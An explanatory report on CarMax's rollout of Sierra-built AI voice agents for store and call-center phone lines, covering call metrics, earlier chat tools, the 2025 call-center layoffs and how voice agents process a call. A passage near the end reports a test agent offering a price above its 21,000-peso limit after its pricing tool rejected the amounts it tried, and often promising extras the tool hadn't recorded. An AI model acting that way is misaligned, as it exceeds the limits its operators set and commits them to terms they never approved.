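# CarMax's use of AI voice agents to answer all inbound customer calls

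## CarMax, its phone lines and how calls are measured

An AI voice agent now answers first when a customer calls a CarMax store or call center. CarMax is the largest used-car retailer in the United States. An AI voice agent is software that talks with callers by phone, looks up or changes records, and can transfer callers to a person. CarMax built its agents with Sierra, which sells AI customer-service software, and put them on its phone lines in May 2026. By September 29, they were answering every inbound call to the stores and call centers, according to CarMax's *Q2 FY2027 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). They answer simple questions and send the rest to staff. CarMax also plans to have them schedule appraisals, test drives and visits to browse the lot (CarMax, 2026).

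### The business

CarMax opened its first store in Richmond, Virginia, in 1993, when it was owned by the electronics chain Circuit City, and became a separate public company in 2002. At the end of February 2026 it had 256 stores in 110 television markets and 27,796 employees, whom it calls associates, according to its *Annual Report Fiscal Year 2026* (2026). Its fiscal year ends in February, so fiscal 2026 ran from March 2025 through February 2026. CarMax introduced the voice agents in the first quarter of fiscal 2027.

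In fiscal 2026 CarMax sold 780,684 used vehicles to consumers and another 538,203 to dealers at its own auctions. Its share of the market for cars up to ten years old was still only about 3.6% in calendar 2025, because the trade is so fragmented. Net earnings fell by half in fiscal 2026, to $247 million, and a new chief executive, Keith Barr, took over in March 2026.

CarMax sells each car at a posted price and does not haggle. A sales consultant in a store generally earns the same commission whichever car the customer buys and however much the customer borrows. This makes phone calls simpler, because any person or software with access to the inventory can tell a caller the price. A dealer who bargains has a reason to stay vague about the price until the customer is on the lot.

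Whether a particular car is still available is harder to answer. PYMNTS's *CarMax Lets AI Take the Call, Not the Sale* (2026) reports Barr's point that every used car is its own SKU, the retail term for a distinct stock item, so no car has a duplicate in stock. CarMax had about 61,000 cars ready for sale at the end of February 2026, and over the year it sold roughly 2,100 a day, or eight per store. At that pace it would sell its entire stock in about a month if it didn't replace the cars, so a shopper who saw one online a few days ago has good reason to check before driving to the store.

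### Why people call

About 94% of the people who bought a car from CarMax in fiscal 2026 had visited it online first, according to the company's own survey. Many callers have presumably already read the listing and call with questions it doesn't cover.

The August 2026 announcement of the voice agents gives store hours and vehicle availability as examples of common questions. Hours can differ between departments of the same store. According to the hours CarMax posts for its West Broad store, near Richmond, the showroom is open from 10 a.m. to 9 p.m. on weekdays, while the service department is open from 7:30 a.m. to 6 p.m. on weekdays and closed on weekends. Someone who calls at 8 a.m. on a Tuesday can therefore reach the service department but not the sales staff.

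A car may be on the lot, on hold for another customer, or on a truck to another store. CarMax will ship virtually any car in its stock between stores, and about 38% of the cars it sold in fiscal 2026 had been moved this way at a customer's request. A call about whether a car is available can therefore easily become a request to transfer it.

Other callers want to sell a car. CarMax buys cars from people whether or not they buy one from the company, after a free appraisal at a store or through an instant offer online. An offer lasts seven days, so a seller may call to book the appraisal and call again to ask whether the offer is still valid. Customers also call about test-drive appointments. According to Salesforce, whose software CarMax uses, an online booking starts a workflow to have the car checked and clean before the customer arrives.

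There is some indirect evidence that customers called about financing. On a 2023 earnings call transcribed by Insider Monkey, a CarMax executive said that Skye, the website's virtual assistant, had kept a good number of calls from reaching the call centers. Those calls concerned loan pre-qualification, shipping cars between stores, and appointments.

Customers also call about problems after a sale. CarMax gives buyers ten days to return a car and a 30-day limited warranty, which runs to 60 or 90 days in six states. CarMax's *I'm having an issue with my car. What do I do?* directs owners under warranty to the nearest store's phone line. Owners with MaxCare, the optional extended service plan, have a separate number for roadside emergencies and another for questions about the plan. The right number depends on the purchase date and the owner's plan, which a driver may not remember when a warning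 light comes on.

### Store lines and customer experience centers

A store's phone number is specific to that location, and people who call it generally want that lot, its service desk, or a salesperson they recently met there.

CarMax's call centers are called customer experience centers, or CECs. Their staff help shoppers nationwide by phone, text and online chat. The company's contact page, *Reach a car-buying expert*, lists one national number for reaching them about shopping, buying, selling or shipping. Another version of the page gives that number's hours as 9 a.m. to 9 p.m. Monday to Saturday and 11 a.m. to 10 p.m. Sunday, local time.

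In July 2020, CarMax (2020) advertised more than 750 jobs in its five centers, which were in or near Atlanta, Kansas City, Phoenix, Raleigh and Richmond. About 450 of the openings were for consultants, who guide shoppers from choosing and financing a car through to pickup or delivery. The other 300 were for assistants, who answer questions, follow up and confirm appointments. Assistants earned $15 an hour, and consultants could earn $22 or more. The company wanted Spanish speakers for roughly 30% of the jobs.

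A later CarMax job advertisement for assistants, from about 2024, adds the duty to "triage incoming calls to the appropriate person or department." The voice agents now do much the same work at the start of every call, so they have taken over a task that was part of a paid job, as well as the work of a recorded menu.

The consultant's job looks much harder to automate. In a job advertisement online in June 2026, CarMax asked consultants to match callers with cars in the inventory, guide them through appraisal and finance applications, arrange delivery and meet sales targets. Some states also require consultants to hold a salesperson's license. According to its annual report, CarMax had 879 sales associates in the centers in February 2026, after job cuts in 2025, and 2,915 in the stores. Center staff earn an hourly wage plus bonuses for moving customers to the next step, while store salespeople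 work mostly on commission, which probably gives them little reason to leave a customer at the desk to answer the phone.

A single purchase can involve both groups. For example, a shopper may arrange a loan with a consultant in Kansas and then collect the car from a salesperson in Texas. CarMax keeps a shared customer record so that the salesperson can see what the consultant did.

Some lines belong to neither group. CarMax Auto Finance, the company's lending arm, services about a million accounts and has its own number for payments and loan payoffs. Customer Relations takes complaints. The head office also has a general inquiry line, and CarMax's job advertisement for a *Coordinator, Customer Relations* describes a person who answers it and routes calls from customers, suppliers and employees. Barr's figure of 100% referred to store and customer experience center calls, so "every call" should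 not be taken to include these other lines.

### Phone menus, queues and lost callers

Most large companies sort their calls with a phone menu, called interactive voice response, or IVR. The caller hears a recorded list and presses a key or says a set word. Webex's *What is IVR?* gives the example "Press 1 for sales" and notes that a menu can also collect an account number or the reason for the call before a person answers. Twilio's *What Is IVR (Interactive Voice Response) for Call Centers?* describes the menu as a replacement for the switchboard operator, with callers now directing themselves. CarMax's stores have used one too, since the company tells owners under warranty to call the store and "select the service option."

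Once the caller has chosen, the system looks for a free employee in the right group. If everyone is busy, the call joins a queue, usually first come, first served.

Average waits grow faster than call volume. One associate whose calls last five minutes on average can handle 12 an hour. If calls arrive at random, call lengths vary at random and nobody hangs up, the average wait in hours is λ / (μ(μ − λ)), where λ is the number of calls arriving per hour and μ is the number the associate can handle. The average wait is 10 minutes with 8 calls an hour, 25 minutes with 10 and 55 minutes with 11.

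For a company in this position, how much the voice agents shorten the wait for staff depends heavily on whether they can finish longer calls, such as bookings. Suppose an associate gets ten calls an hour, averaging five minutes each, and callers wait an average of 25 minutes. If software takes two calls of average length, the wait falls to 10 minutes. If it instead takes two one-minute questions about opening hours, those two callers avoid the queue, but the remaining calls average six minutes and the wait is still 24 minutes. The call figures are invented, and the waits are calculated using the textbook model of a queue with one server.

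Some callers give up when they are kept on hold for a long time. Some phone systems reduce this problem by offering a callback, which lets the caller hang up, keep their place in line, and get a call when an employee is free. Salesforce markets this feature partly by claiming that fewer callers give up.

A menu can lose callers earlier. A buyer whose registration papers have not arrived has to guess whether to choose sales or service. If the guess is wrong, the buyer waits in one queue, explains the problem to someone who cannot help, and then joins the back of another queue. If the second employee also transfers the call, the buyer may have to explain the problem a third time. Bret Taylor, Sierra's chief executive, pitched the CarMax agents as a way to avoid these repeated transfers, but he had a commercial interest in doing so.

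Some calls come in when no employee is there to take them. A store's service desk closes hours before its showroom does. Customer Relations closes at 8 p.m. Eastern, which is 5 p.m. in California, where CarMax has 34 stores, more than in any other state. Software can answer at any hour, but a caller whose problem needs a person still has to wait until morning.

Lost calls can be expensive, because a shopper who cannot find out whether a car is available may well buy one elsewhere. CarMax made an average gross profit of $2,105 on each used car it sold at retail in the quarter that ended in August 2026. However, most calls do not end in a sale, and many people who hang up will try again or use the website.

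### How companies count calls

Four measures come up again and again in claims about automated phone service, and they are easy to confuse.

A transfer occurs when an AI voice agent passes a call to an associate. For example, if a man bought a car six days ago and wants to return it because the seat hurts his back, the agent asks which store sold it to him and puts him through. This transfer is appropriate because a return needs a person. A transfer to the wrong department, however, is the same problem callers had with phone menus.

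An abandoned call is one where the caller hangs up before getting help. For example, a woman calling to ask about selling her car might give up after nine minutes on hold. Companies count abandoned calls differently, and many exclude callers who hang up within the first few seconds, assuming they dialed a wrong number.

The containment rate is the share of inquiries that end with the automated system, without a live employee. For example, a call is contained if someone asks when the West Broad showroom closes on Sunday, hears "7 p.m." and hangs up. Contained calls are easy to count because the phone system records whether an employee joined.

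The resolution rate is the share of calls in which the caller's need was met, and it depends on who decides whether it was met. For example, a caller might ask whether a sedan is still for sale, hear from the agent that it is, and drive forty minutes to find it on hold for somebody else. One common rule treats a call as resolved if the same person does not call back about the same matter within a few days. If he didn't call back, this call would count as resolved, though he would disagree. A company could instead survey callers or have reviewers listen to recordings, and each method would give a different rate for the same week of calls.

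Suppose 100 people call. Forty of the calls end with the AI agent, with 30 callers getting an answer and 10 giving up in annoyance. The agent transfers the other 60 callers, of whom 50 get help and 10 hang up in the queue. Containment is 40% and resolution is 80%. Abandonment is 10%, or 20% if the company includes the callers who gave up on the agent. If the agent transferred fewer callers, and 10 people whom an associate would have helped hung up on it instead, containment would rise to 50% and resolution would fall to 70%, so a company that tracked only containment would think its service had improved.

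CarMax has mostly talked about whether calls are resolved. On the September call, Barr said the aim was for customers to settle their inquiries with the AI or reach the right associate directly, which makes a good transfer part of the service. The August announcement reported more resolved calls and a lower rate of unresolved ones, but it gave no figures and didn't define "resolved". It is therefore unclear how CarMax would count a call that the agent promptly transfers to the right desk if the caller then hangs up after ten minutes on hold.

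## Before the voice agents: chat tools and call-center cuts, 2023 to April 2026

CarMax used AI to write text for customers and chat with them for several years before using it on its phone lines. In some of these projects an employee checked the software's work or handled the conversation, while in others the software answered customers directly.

### Review summaries

By May 2022 CarMax was using large language models from OpenAI to summarize customer reviews on its car research pages. These AI models are trained on text and can interpret a request and compose a reply. A single kind of car can have thousands of reviews, and the software reduced them to a few sentences. An employee then checked that the summary made sense in context and sounded like CarMax.

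CarMax wanted summaries for 5,000 pages and estimated that writing them manually would take about 11 years, according to Microsoft's *CarMax puts customers first with car research tools powered by Azure OpenAI* (2022). With Azure OpenAI it took a few months, and editors approved 80% of the texts. Microsoft supplied the service and had a reason to pick flattering numbers, but even at that approval rate CarMax needed the editors, who would have rejected about 1,000 of every 5,000 drafts. Rejecting a bad draft took an editor little time, but no editor reviews what a voice agent says before the caller hears it.

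The 80% also measures only what the editors accepted. Someone who reads a short summary without reading the thousands of reviews behind it will notice clumsy writing more easily than a wrong account of what owners thought of the car.

Shamim Mohammad, CarMax's technology chief, later told Melendez (2024), in *CarMax CTO*, that summarizing the reviews and organizing the vehicle information without AI would have taken 200 or 300 writers years. CarMax probably wouldn't have hired that many people for the job, so this isn't a count of jobs that the software replaced.

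### Software for the call-center staff

CarMax also bought software from Cresta, which sells AI tools for call centers, to help the employees who answered customers. Cresta started with a pilot in CarMax's online chat, where associates still handled the conversations. In an undated account that seems to be from about 2024, Cresta reports that associates spent less time on each chat and could manage more chats at once, and that new employees learned the job quickly. It quotes one associate as saying, "Please don't take my Cresta away," but gives no figures for these results.

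The AI software also gave supervisors a live view of how associates were doing, and supervisors coached them using a set list of "Vital Chat Behaviors."

A second tool helps associates with the many rules they need to know, since requirements differ across the 41 states where CarMax sells cars. In June 2023 Bill Nash, then the chief executive, told investors that the company was testing a way for center staff to look up state-specific information, according to Insider Monkey's transcript of the call. This was probably the start of Rhodes, an in-house lookup tool that Mohammad described to Chandna in an interview in *Gen AI Present and Future*. Rhodes saves associates from searching several portals. It also runs on OpenAI models, but its answer goes to an employee, who can notice if it looks wrong before telling the customer.

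### Skye

Skye, the virtual assistant on CarMax's website, answers customers without an employee's help. CarMax introduced it in 2020 to help shoppers find vehicle details, look into financing and schedule appointments, according to Auto Remarketing's *ChatGPT app represents the latest step in CarMax’s ongoing AI evolution*.

In 2023 Skye did this mostly by sending links, such as one for booking an appointment. Nash called this "kind of the first version" and said he expected Skye to hold a back-and-forth conversation later, without needing the link. He also wanted to connect it to CarMax's instant offers for people selling a car. Enrique Mayor-Mora, the finance chief, said on the same call that even this version had made a material difference to the efficiency of CarMax's operating model, but he didn't give a figure.

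By the fall of 2025 CarMax had Skye 2.0, an "agentic" version, which usually means the software can carry out steps itself as well as reply. CarMax said in February 2026 that Skye was handling tens of thousands of conversations a week (CarMax, 2026). CarMax sells about 15,000 cars a week to consumers, so that is more than one conversation per car sold, though many of the people chatting will never buy one.

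Mohammad said Skye takes routine questions and the consultants take the complex ones. That division doesn't settle who is responsible when a routine answer is wrong. Diane Cafritz, CarMax's chief innovation and people officer, told Auto Remarketing that the company builds its AI tools with "human oversight." It also has an internal group, with members from legal, cybersecurity, data and user experience, that advises teams considering a new use of AI. But employees can't plausibly read tens of thousands of conversations a week before the replies go out. They have to check Skye mainly by testing it beforehand or reviewing chats afterwards, and the same is true of the voice agents.

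### The 30% improvement in containment

On CarMax's earnings call of June 20, 2025, Mayor-Mora gave the best-known figure for Skye, a 30% improvement in its containment rate over the past year, according to the transcript in StatementDog's *車美仕 (KMX) 2026 Q1 法說會逐字稿*. He didn't give the rate itself, which is the share of inquiries that Skye finished without an employee.

Without the starting rate, the size of the improvement is unclear. Going from 30% to 39% is a 30% improvement, and so is going from 60% to 78%. The difference is clearest in the work left for staff, which the table below compares for 10,000 conversations a year earlier and 10,000 now, using invented starting rates.

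| Starting rate | Rate after a 30% rise | Left for staff before | Left for staff after | Fall in staff's work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13% | 9,000 | 8,700 | 3% |
| 30% | 39% | 7,000 | 6,100 | 13% |
| 60% | 78% | 4,000 | 2,200 | 45% |

A call-center manager would barely notice the improvement in the first case, but in the last case could move nearly half of the chat staff to other work. People who say that a rate improved by 30% usually mean the relative change, but Mayor-Mora might have meant 30 percentage points, which would have raised a rate of 30% to 60%.

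Even the starting rate wouldn't be enough to work out how much work the staff had left, because the number of conversations can change too. If, for example, containment rose from 30% to 39% while the number of conversations grew from 10,000 to 12,000, the staff would have 7,320 to deal with, up from 7,000.

Larridin's *CarMax AI Adoption Tracker* (2026), compiled by an AI software vendor, gives one clue to the actual level. It puts the share of questions that Skye answers independently at over 50%, up 20% in a year, and cites CarMax's results for the quarter that ended in November 2025. If that is right, and the 20% is a relative change, the share was a little over 40% a year earlier. That would put Skye between the second and third rows of the table. But the figure is second-hand, and "answers independently" may not mean the same thing as containment.

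Mayor-Mora also said on the June call that the productivity of customer experience consultants had risen by 24% in a year, and that CarMax's performance against its targets for responding to phone and web inquiries had improved by double digits. He credited AI with much of the gain in efficiency, but he didn't define productivity. If it means sales per consultant, a busy quarter would raise it even without AI, and CarMax sold 9% more cars to consumers that quarter than a year before. The improvement in responding to inquiries means CarMax was already getting better at answering its phones a year before the voice agents arrived, which matters for judging their effect.

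### The ChatGPT app

On February 27, 2026, CarMax released an app inside ChatGPT and said it was the first US auto retailer to do so. A shopper can type a request such as "an SUV with a third row under $25,000" and browse matching cars from CarMax's current stock. Autotrader, Carfax and CarGurus already had car-shopping tools in ChatGPT, but those companies mainly list cars that other businesses sell.

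CarMax runs its Skye assistant on its own website. In the app, it gave up some control over the conversation, because shoppers talk to another company's chatbot and CarMax supplies the inventory and prices.

Someone who wants to sell a car can learn what CarMax has recently offered for the same make and model, but has to go to CarMax's website for an actual offer. This limit is sensible because a mistake in an offer could cost CarMax thousands of dollars, while a wrong search result mostly wastes the shopper's time.

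CarMax announced no sales or usage results with the launch. It said it was evaluating how people used the app before deciding whether to expand it. Cafritz told Auto Remarketing that in early tests, customers were more likely to take the next step when they got more relevant guidance, but she was describing CarMax's online AI tools in general and gave no numbers.

### Falling sales and a savings target

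By the time the app came out, CarMax had already cut its call-center staff, and its sales and earnings had fallen. CarMax (2025) reported on September 25 that it had sold 5.4% fewer cars to consumers in the June-to-August quarter than a year earlier, and that net earnings were down 28%, to $95.4 million. Sales at comparable stores fell 6.3% when investors had expected a small rise, and the shares dropped 20%, according to Axios' *Sudden depreciation in used car values hits CarMax hard* (2025). Nash pointed to a rapid fall in used-car values and aggressive pricing by competitors. Many people had also bought cars earlier that year to get ahead of expected tariffs.

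Quarterly revenue at Carvana, CarMax's online rival, rose 55% to $5.6 billion, Virginia Business reported that November, so the market can't have been CarMax's whole problem.

On the day of the September results, CarMax set a target of cutting at least $150 million from its selling, general and administrative expenses over 18 months. These expenses include wages, advertising and rent, but not the cost of the cars. Most of the savings were to show up in the "exit rate" at the end of fiscal 2027, meaning that by February 2027 CarMax wanted to be spending at a pace $150 million a year lower, a cut of about 6%.

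AI was part of the plan from the start. On the September earnings call, Mayor-Mora named Skye and Skye 2.0 among the projects that would make CarMax more efficient, according to CIO Dive. He also expected savings from retiring old computer systems and paying for fewer software licenses. CarMax was also using AI to review its contracts with suppliers more often. The company planned to put some of the savings back into things that directly helped sales.

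### The job cuts of autumn 2025

About a month later, in the last week of October, CarMax eliminated about 350 jobs. Some reports said most of the jobs were in its customer experience centers, but according to Virginia Business' *Fortune 500 retailer CarMax lays off 350 employees* (2025), which had details from the company by email, all of them were. Fifty-five of the jobs were in Virginia, including 25 in the Richmond area.

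In a statement quoted in WTVR's *CarMax cuts hundreds of jobs, 'remains confident' in long-term strategy* (2025), CarMax said it had conducted "a comprehensive review of our CECs," had made "several processes and technological improvements" to its customer communication support, and could now combine some teams. The statement didn't mention AI or name any product. MotorBiscuit, a car news site, paraphrased it more strongly, writing that "new technologies" had made certain positions redundant.

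The company offered severance pay, career support and the chance to apply for other jobs at CarMax. Several laid-off workers told the Richmond news outlet 12 On Your Side that they had learned of their dismissal in a short video call, or only when they could no longer get into the company's systems. One said the affected teams had believed their jobs were safe. MotorBiscuit, which relayed these accounts, also collected Reddit comments in which some workers alleged that CarMax had used prerecorded dismissal messages, which they called "inhumane."

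Some workers commenting on Reddit explained the cuts differently. They said CarMax had created many of the jobs during the sales surge after the pandemic, when call volume was at a record, and that these were among the first it cut. A few thought the cuts were overdue because the teams supporting transactions had become inefficient and no longer had enough work. The comments are anonymous and hard to check, but if they are right, CarMax was partly reversing its earlier hiring and would have cut some of these jobs even without Skye.

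On November 6, a few days after the layoffs, CarMax announced that it was dismissing its chief executive, Nash, effective December 1. The dismissal followed lagging sales and a fall in the share price that had halved the company's market value that year, according to Bloomberg's *CarMax Slumps After Terminating CEO, Earnings Miss* (2025). The shares fell as much as another 15% that morning. Board member David McCreight became interim chief executive (WTVR, 2025), and Keith Barr succeeded him on March 16, 2026.

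On the December 18 earnings call, interim executive chair Tom Folliard called recent results "unacceptable," and McCreight said that CarMax's expenses were too high and its prices had drifted upward, according to AllMind's *Q3 2026 Carmax Inc Earnings Call*. CarMax had sold 8% fewer cars to consumers in the quarter than a year earlier, and earnings per share had fallen from 81 cents to 43 cents. Part of the drop came from 8 cents per share of restructuring costs, mainly for the change of chief executive and the call-center layoffs.

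On the same call, Mayor-Mora put the reduction in the center workforce at approximately 30% and described it as the first significant step toward the $150 million. He attributed it to better processes and technology, which had made associates more efficient, and to customers being able to do more of their shopping themselves. He didn't say how much of the reduction came from each, or from AI.

### How large the cut was

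CarMax didn't give the size of the centers with either figure, but if 350 jobs were 30% of the workforce, the centers had about 1,170 people before the cuts and about 820 after. This is an estimate from two rounded numbers. If the true share was between 27% and 33%, the starting workforce was between about 1,060 and 1,300. The estimate would also be off if the 30% included people who left on their own and weren't replaced.

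CarMax's annual report allows a rough check. It lists 879 sales associates in the centers in February 2026. Adding back the 350 layoffs gives 1,229, of which 350 is 28%. The match isn't exact, and the report may leave out some center staff who aren't in sales, but a starting workforce of around 1,200 is quite plausible. The layoffs were therefore small for a company of about 30,000 people but very large for the centers.

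Lower sales alone would not explain a cut of this size. A center that handles 8% fewer sales might need 8% fewer people, but CarMax cut more than three times that share. The rest could have come from AI tools, ordinary website improvements, earlier overstaffing, or a decision to accept slower service. CarMax hasn't said publicly how much each contributed, so outsiders can't tell how many of the 350 jobs Skye replaced.

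The voice agents did not directly replace any of the 350 people who left. CarMax may already have been planning the agents at the time of the cuts, but they didn't start taking calls until May 2026, about half a year later. The call centers had lost almost a third of their staff by then, which complicates any comparison of CarMax's phone service before and after the change. If callers waited longer for a person in the winter after the layoffs, the voice agents would look better compared with those months than with the summer of 2025.

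### From $150 million to $200 million

The call-center cuts could supply only a small part of the $150 million in savings CarMax wanted. At the $15 to $22 an hour it advertised for center jobs in 2020, 350 full-time employees would earn between $11 million and $16 million a year. Pay has probably risen and benefits cost extra, but even double the higher figure would be only about a fifth of the $150 million.

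By the time it reported on the quarter that ended in May 2026, CarMax had raised the target to $200 million a year by the end of fiscal 2027, and it said it was on track. It also cut almost 150 more employees in 2026. Its selling, general and administrative expenses in the May quarter were $635.2 million, $24.5 million less than a year earlier, even though it spent more on advertising. Lower pay and benefits accounted for most of the decrease. The voice agents can have contributed very little to the decrease, because they only came into use in the last month of the quarter.

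## May 2026: how the voice agent handles a call

People who call a CarMax store can now say what they want instead of picking from a menu. According to CarMax, the agent asks questions to work out what callers need before answering them or transferring the call. The company also says the agent works the same way regardless of call volume, time of day or time zone.

CarMax hasn't said which AI models the agent uses, which CarMax computer systems it can search, or how long callers wait for a reply. Sierra's page about CarMax repeats the press release. But Sierra has described its general platform in some detail, and researchers have built and timed similar agents, so we can work out roughly what happens during a call.

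### Sierra

Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, and Clay Bavor, a former Google executive, founded Sierra in early 2024 (SiliconANGLE, *AI agent startup Sierra valued at $15B in new $950M funding round*, 2026). Investors valued the company at $15 billion in May 2026, the month CarMax's agents went live. In November, Sierra announced in *Series F (Building the digital front door)* (2026) that it was raising another $1.75 billion at a $30 billion valuation. Its revenue had passed $400 million by then (Stanciuc, *Sierra raises $1.75B at a $30B valuation for AI customer service agents*, 2026).

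Sierra's platform uses more than 15 models to run its agents, according to Sierra's *Constellation of models*. Taylor told reporters that the platform combines base models from OpenAI and Anthropic with layers Sierra developed (Quartz, 2026). It sends simple jobs, such as checking inventory, to models that respond quickly. If one provider slows down or fails, the platform switches to an equivalent model from another.

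The company that buys the agent decides what the agent may do and supplies its policies, information, tone, and connections to the company's computer systems. A bank's agent and a retailer's agent can therefore share most of their software but have very different abilities, so Sierra's general claims aren't enough to establish what CarMax's agent does.

### A call about one car

Suppose a man has seen a gray Honda CR-V on CarMax's website. He calls the store and says, "Hi, I'm calling about the gray CR-V. Is it still there?"

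The software first has to detect that he has finished speaking. His voice arrives in short slices of audio, and a small program called a voice activity detector labels each slice as speech or silence. *Building Enterprise Realtime Voice Agents from Scratch* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a paper from a Salesforce team, describes an agent that treats the caller's turn as over after 700 milliseconds of silence. A fixed wait works badly when a caller pauses to find a stock number on a screen, so some systems add a second program that checks whether the sentence sounds complete. Sierra trained its own detector for noisy calls with several people talking, and reports in *Engineering low-latency voice agents* that it saves hundreds of milliseconds.

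Meanwhile, a speech recognition model turns the audio into text. It produces provisional transcripts while the man is talking and revises them as it gets more audio. In the Salesforce agent, only the final version goes to the large language model, which also receives the conversation so far, its instructions, and a list of the tools it can use.

If the store has two gray CR-Vs, the agent needs to ask which one he means. This is presumably the kind of clarifying question CarMax has in mind. He says it's the 2021.

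The language model now makes a tool call, meaning it writes a structured request to another program instead of words to speak. This request is to search the store's inventory for a gray 2021 Honda CR-V. An ordinary program runs the search and returns a record showing that the car is on hold for another customer until 6 p.m. This information isn't in the model's training data, so the accuracy of its answer depends on the record.

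The model then runs again to turn the record into a reply, which is partly why lookups are slow. *Hiding Tool Latency in On-Device Cascaded Voice Agent through Speculative Execution* (2026) gives the usual order: the system finalizes the transcript, runs the model to choose a tool, runs the tool, runs the model again to write the answer, and then speaks it.

The reply should be short, since a caller can't skim it. The agent might say, "That one's on hold for another customer until six tonight. Would you like me to look for a similar one?" On Sierra's platform, other software checks the wording before it reaches the customer. A speech synthesis model then reads it aloud, usually starting the first sentence while the language model is still writing the second. Sierra also stores audio of common phrases, such as greetings, so they can play immediately.

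The man asks if he can be next in line for the car. Let's assume CarMax hasn't given the agent a way to arrange that, so it transfers him. Sierra promises in *Building more human voice experiences* that callers won't have to repeat anything after a handoff. For that to work, the software has to send the associate details with the call, such as "Wants the gray 2021 CR-V, on hold until 6, asks to be next."

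CarMax promises "smoother transitions" but hasn't said whether associates get a summary like this. A salesperson who picks up a phone on the showroom floor might not have a screen to read it on, as a call center consultant does. A summary can also pass on a mistake. If the software recorded "2021" when the man said "2020," the associate starts with the wrong car, so confirming the details with the caller is worth the few seconds it takes.

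### How long the caller waits

The best public timings come from *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta et al., 2026). The researchers, most of them at a freight company, played the same recorded lines to three agents that negotiated trucking rates in Spanish. They measured the time from the end of the caller's line to the start of the audible answer. Two of the agents were cascades, which chain separate models for recognition, language and speech. The team built one with the Pipecat toolkit and the other with LiveKit.

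The table gives a rough latency budget for the reply about the CR-V. It combines rounded figures from different systems, so it is an estimate for a typical cascade and not for CarMax's agent.

| Stage | Added wait (ms) | Figures from |
|---|---|---|
| Audio travels to the agent and back | 190 | Popoca Moran and colleagues |
| Silence before the agent treats the turn as over | 580 | Popoca Moran and colleagues |
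| Recognition finishes the transcript | 0 (takes 230, but during the silence) | Popoca Moran and colleagues |
| Language model begins its output | 690 | Popoca Moran and colleagues |
| Tool call, including the extra model run | 1,000 | Popoca Moran and colleagues |
| Language model completes its opening sentence | 140 | Qiu and colleagues |
| Speech synthesis produces its first audio | 220 | Qiu and colleagues |
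| Total | 2,820 | |

The total is close to the waits in the freight test, where the median for replies that involved a tool call was 2,810 ms with Pipecat and 3,231 ms with LiveKit. The test didn't go through the telephone network, which would add some delay. Neither the estimate nor the test includes checks by other models.

People answer each other much faster, most often after a gap of about 200 ms, according to Levinson and Torreira's review *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language*. Task-based phone calls are a fairer comparison, and English speakers arranging travel by phone took 380 ms on average. The agent in the table takes about seven times as long.

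People can reply within 200 ms only because they prepare their answer while the other person is still talking. Finding and encoding a word takes upwards of 600 ms, according to *Gesture, spatial cognition and the evolution of language*.

Software can work ahead in a similar way. Sierra says its platform predicts the next steps and fetches data for them early, and that it loads a known customer's order as soon as they call. An agent at CarMax could start searching for gray CR-Vs before the man finished his sentence. This could cut most of the tool call's 1,000 ms from the wait if the prediction was right, and would only add an unnecessary search if it was wrong.

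The agent can also say something like "let me check that for you" so the caller knows the line isn't dead, though the answer takes just as long. Popoca Moran and colleagues cite earlier research in which delays beyond four seconds made conversations with AI agents noticeably worse. All three of their agents had a median wait under four seconds, but each took longer than that on more than 5% of its replies.

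A company's own latency figures need careful reading because they depend on when timing starts. The Salesforce team's main figure of 755 ms adds 296 ms for the language model, 143 ms to complete a sentence and 316 ms for speech. It leaves out the 700 ms of silence before the agent starts working, so a caller would have waited nearly twice as long. Pipecat and LiveKit also understated the wait in the freight test, by 9% and 22% respectively. Sierra says it measures from the actual end of the customer's speech to the agent's first relevant words, ignoring filler. This is the right interval, but Sierra didn't publish the result in that account.

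*EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 voice agents on simulated calls to an airline, a hospital personnel office and an IT help desk. The three most accurate cascades took more than five seconds on average when a reply needed a tool call. Two others took less than 2.7 seconds but made more mistakes. Answering a question about one car is easier than rebooking a flight, so CarMax can probably use a fast model for it without losing much accuracy.

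### Models that work directly with speech

Some newer models take in audio and produce audio, without separate models for speech recognition and synthesis. In the freight test, this design wasn't much faster. OpenAI's GPT-Live had a median wait of 2,445 ms, compared with 2,616 ms for the Pipecat cascade, a difference too small to rule out chance. Pipecat was faster on replies without a tool call. OpenAI advertises 0.8 seconds for GPT-Live, but most of the wait came from processing and transport that this figure seems to exclude.

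GPT-Live's advantage was that it heard better. It got 2.9% of money amounts wrong, while the two cascades got about 13% wrong. Bogavelli and colleagues also found that speech-to-speech models were much better at speaking at the right moment, scoring about 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the cascades scored 0.28 to 0.58.

They can be harder to control, though. GPT-Live often started speaking before the result of its tool call had arrived. In one call it offered 24,000 pesos, above its limit of 21,000, after the pricing tool had rejected the amounts it tried. In 61 of 77 calls it offered the trucker at least one extra that the tool hadn't recorded, compared with 16 and 20 calls for the cascades. A CarMax agent that behaved this way might tell the man his CR-V was available a second before the tool result showed it was on hold.

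Sierra says its platform can use such models but that large companies usually need more reliability and a clearer record of what the system did. Its engineers say that you still can't query a company database in "voice tokens," the units in which these models handle sound. The post is undated and may be outdated, since the technology is changing quickly, but GPT-Live also hands its tool calls to a separate text model. CarMax's agent is therefore probably a cascade, though neither CarMax nor Sierra has said so.

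A cascade also produces text between its stages, so other software can inspect that text before the caller hears the reply. A model that converts speech directly to speech may produce no text to inspect until its spoken reply has begun.

### Interruptions

Levinson and Torreira analyzed 348 American phone conversations and found that people talked over each other at about 30% of the changes of speaker. Most of the overlaps they examined involved a backchannel, a word like "yeah" or "mm-hm" that shows the listener is following but doesn't want to take a turn. An agent should keep talking through a backchannel but stop at once if the caller says, "No, the other one."

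In the freight test, Pipecat stopped speaking for 26 of 28 backchannels and LiveKit for 21 of 22. Sometimes the agents also took the backchannel as an answer. In one call, a trucker had asked for 18,000 pesos, the agent began to offer sixteen thousand and something, and the recorded trucker said "Ok." The agent registered a deal at 16,500 and hung up. Its log contained the whole message it had planned to speak, with the "Ok" right after a question asking for agreement, but the trucker had heard only the beginning. The same thing happened in 3 of 15 calls with Pipecat, 2 of 15 with LiveKit and none with GPT-Live.

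These are small numbers from toolkits with their default settings, and a commercial product should do better. But the same mistake could happen at CarMax. Suppose the agent begins, "I can transfer you to the store, or I can look for another CR-V nearby," and the man says "okay" halfway through. For now he would just get a transfer he didn't want, but the mistake would matter more if the agent were booking appointments. One remedy is to log only the words that played before the interruption. Another is to require a clear yes to a complete question before the agent changes anything.

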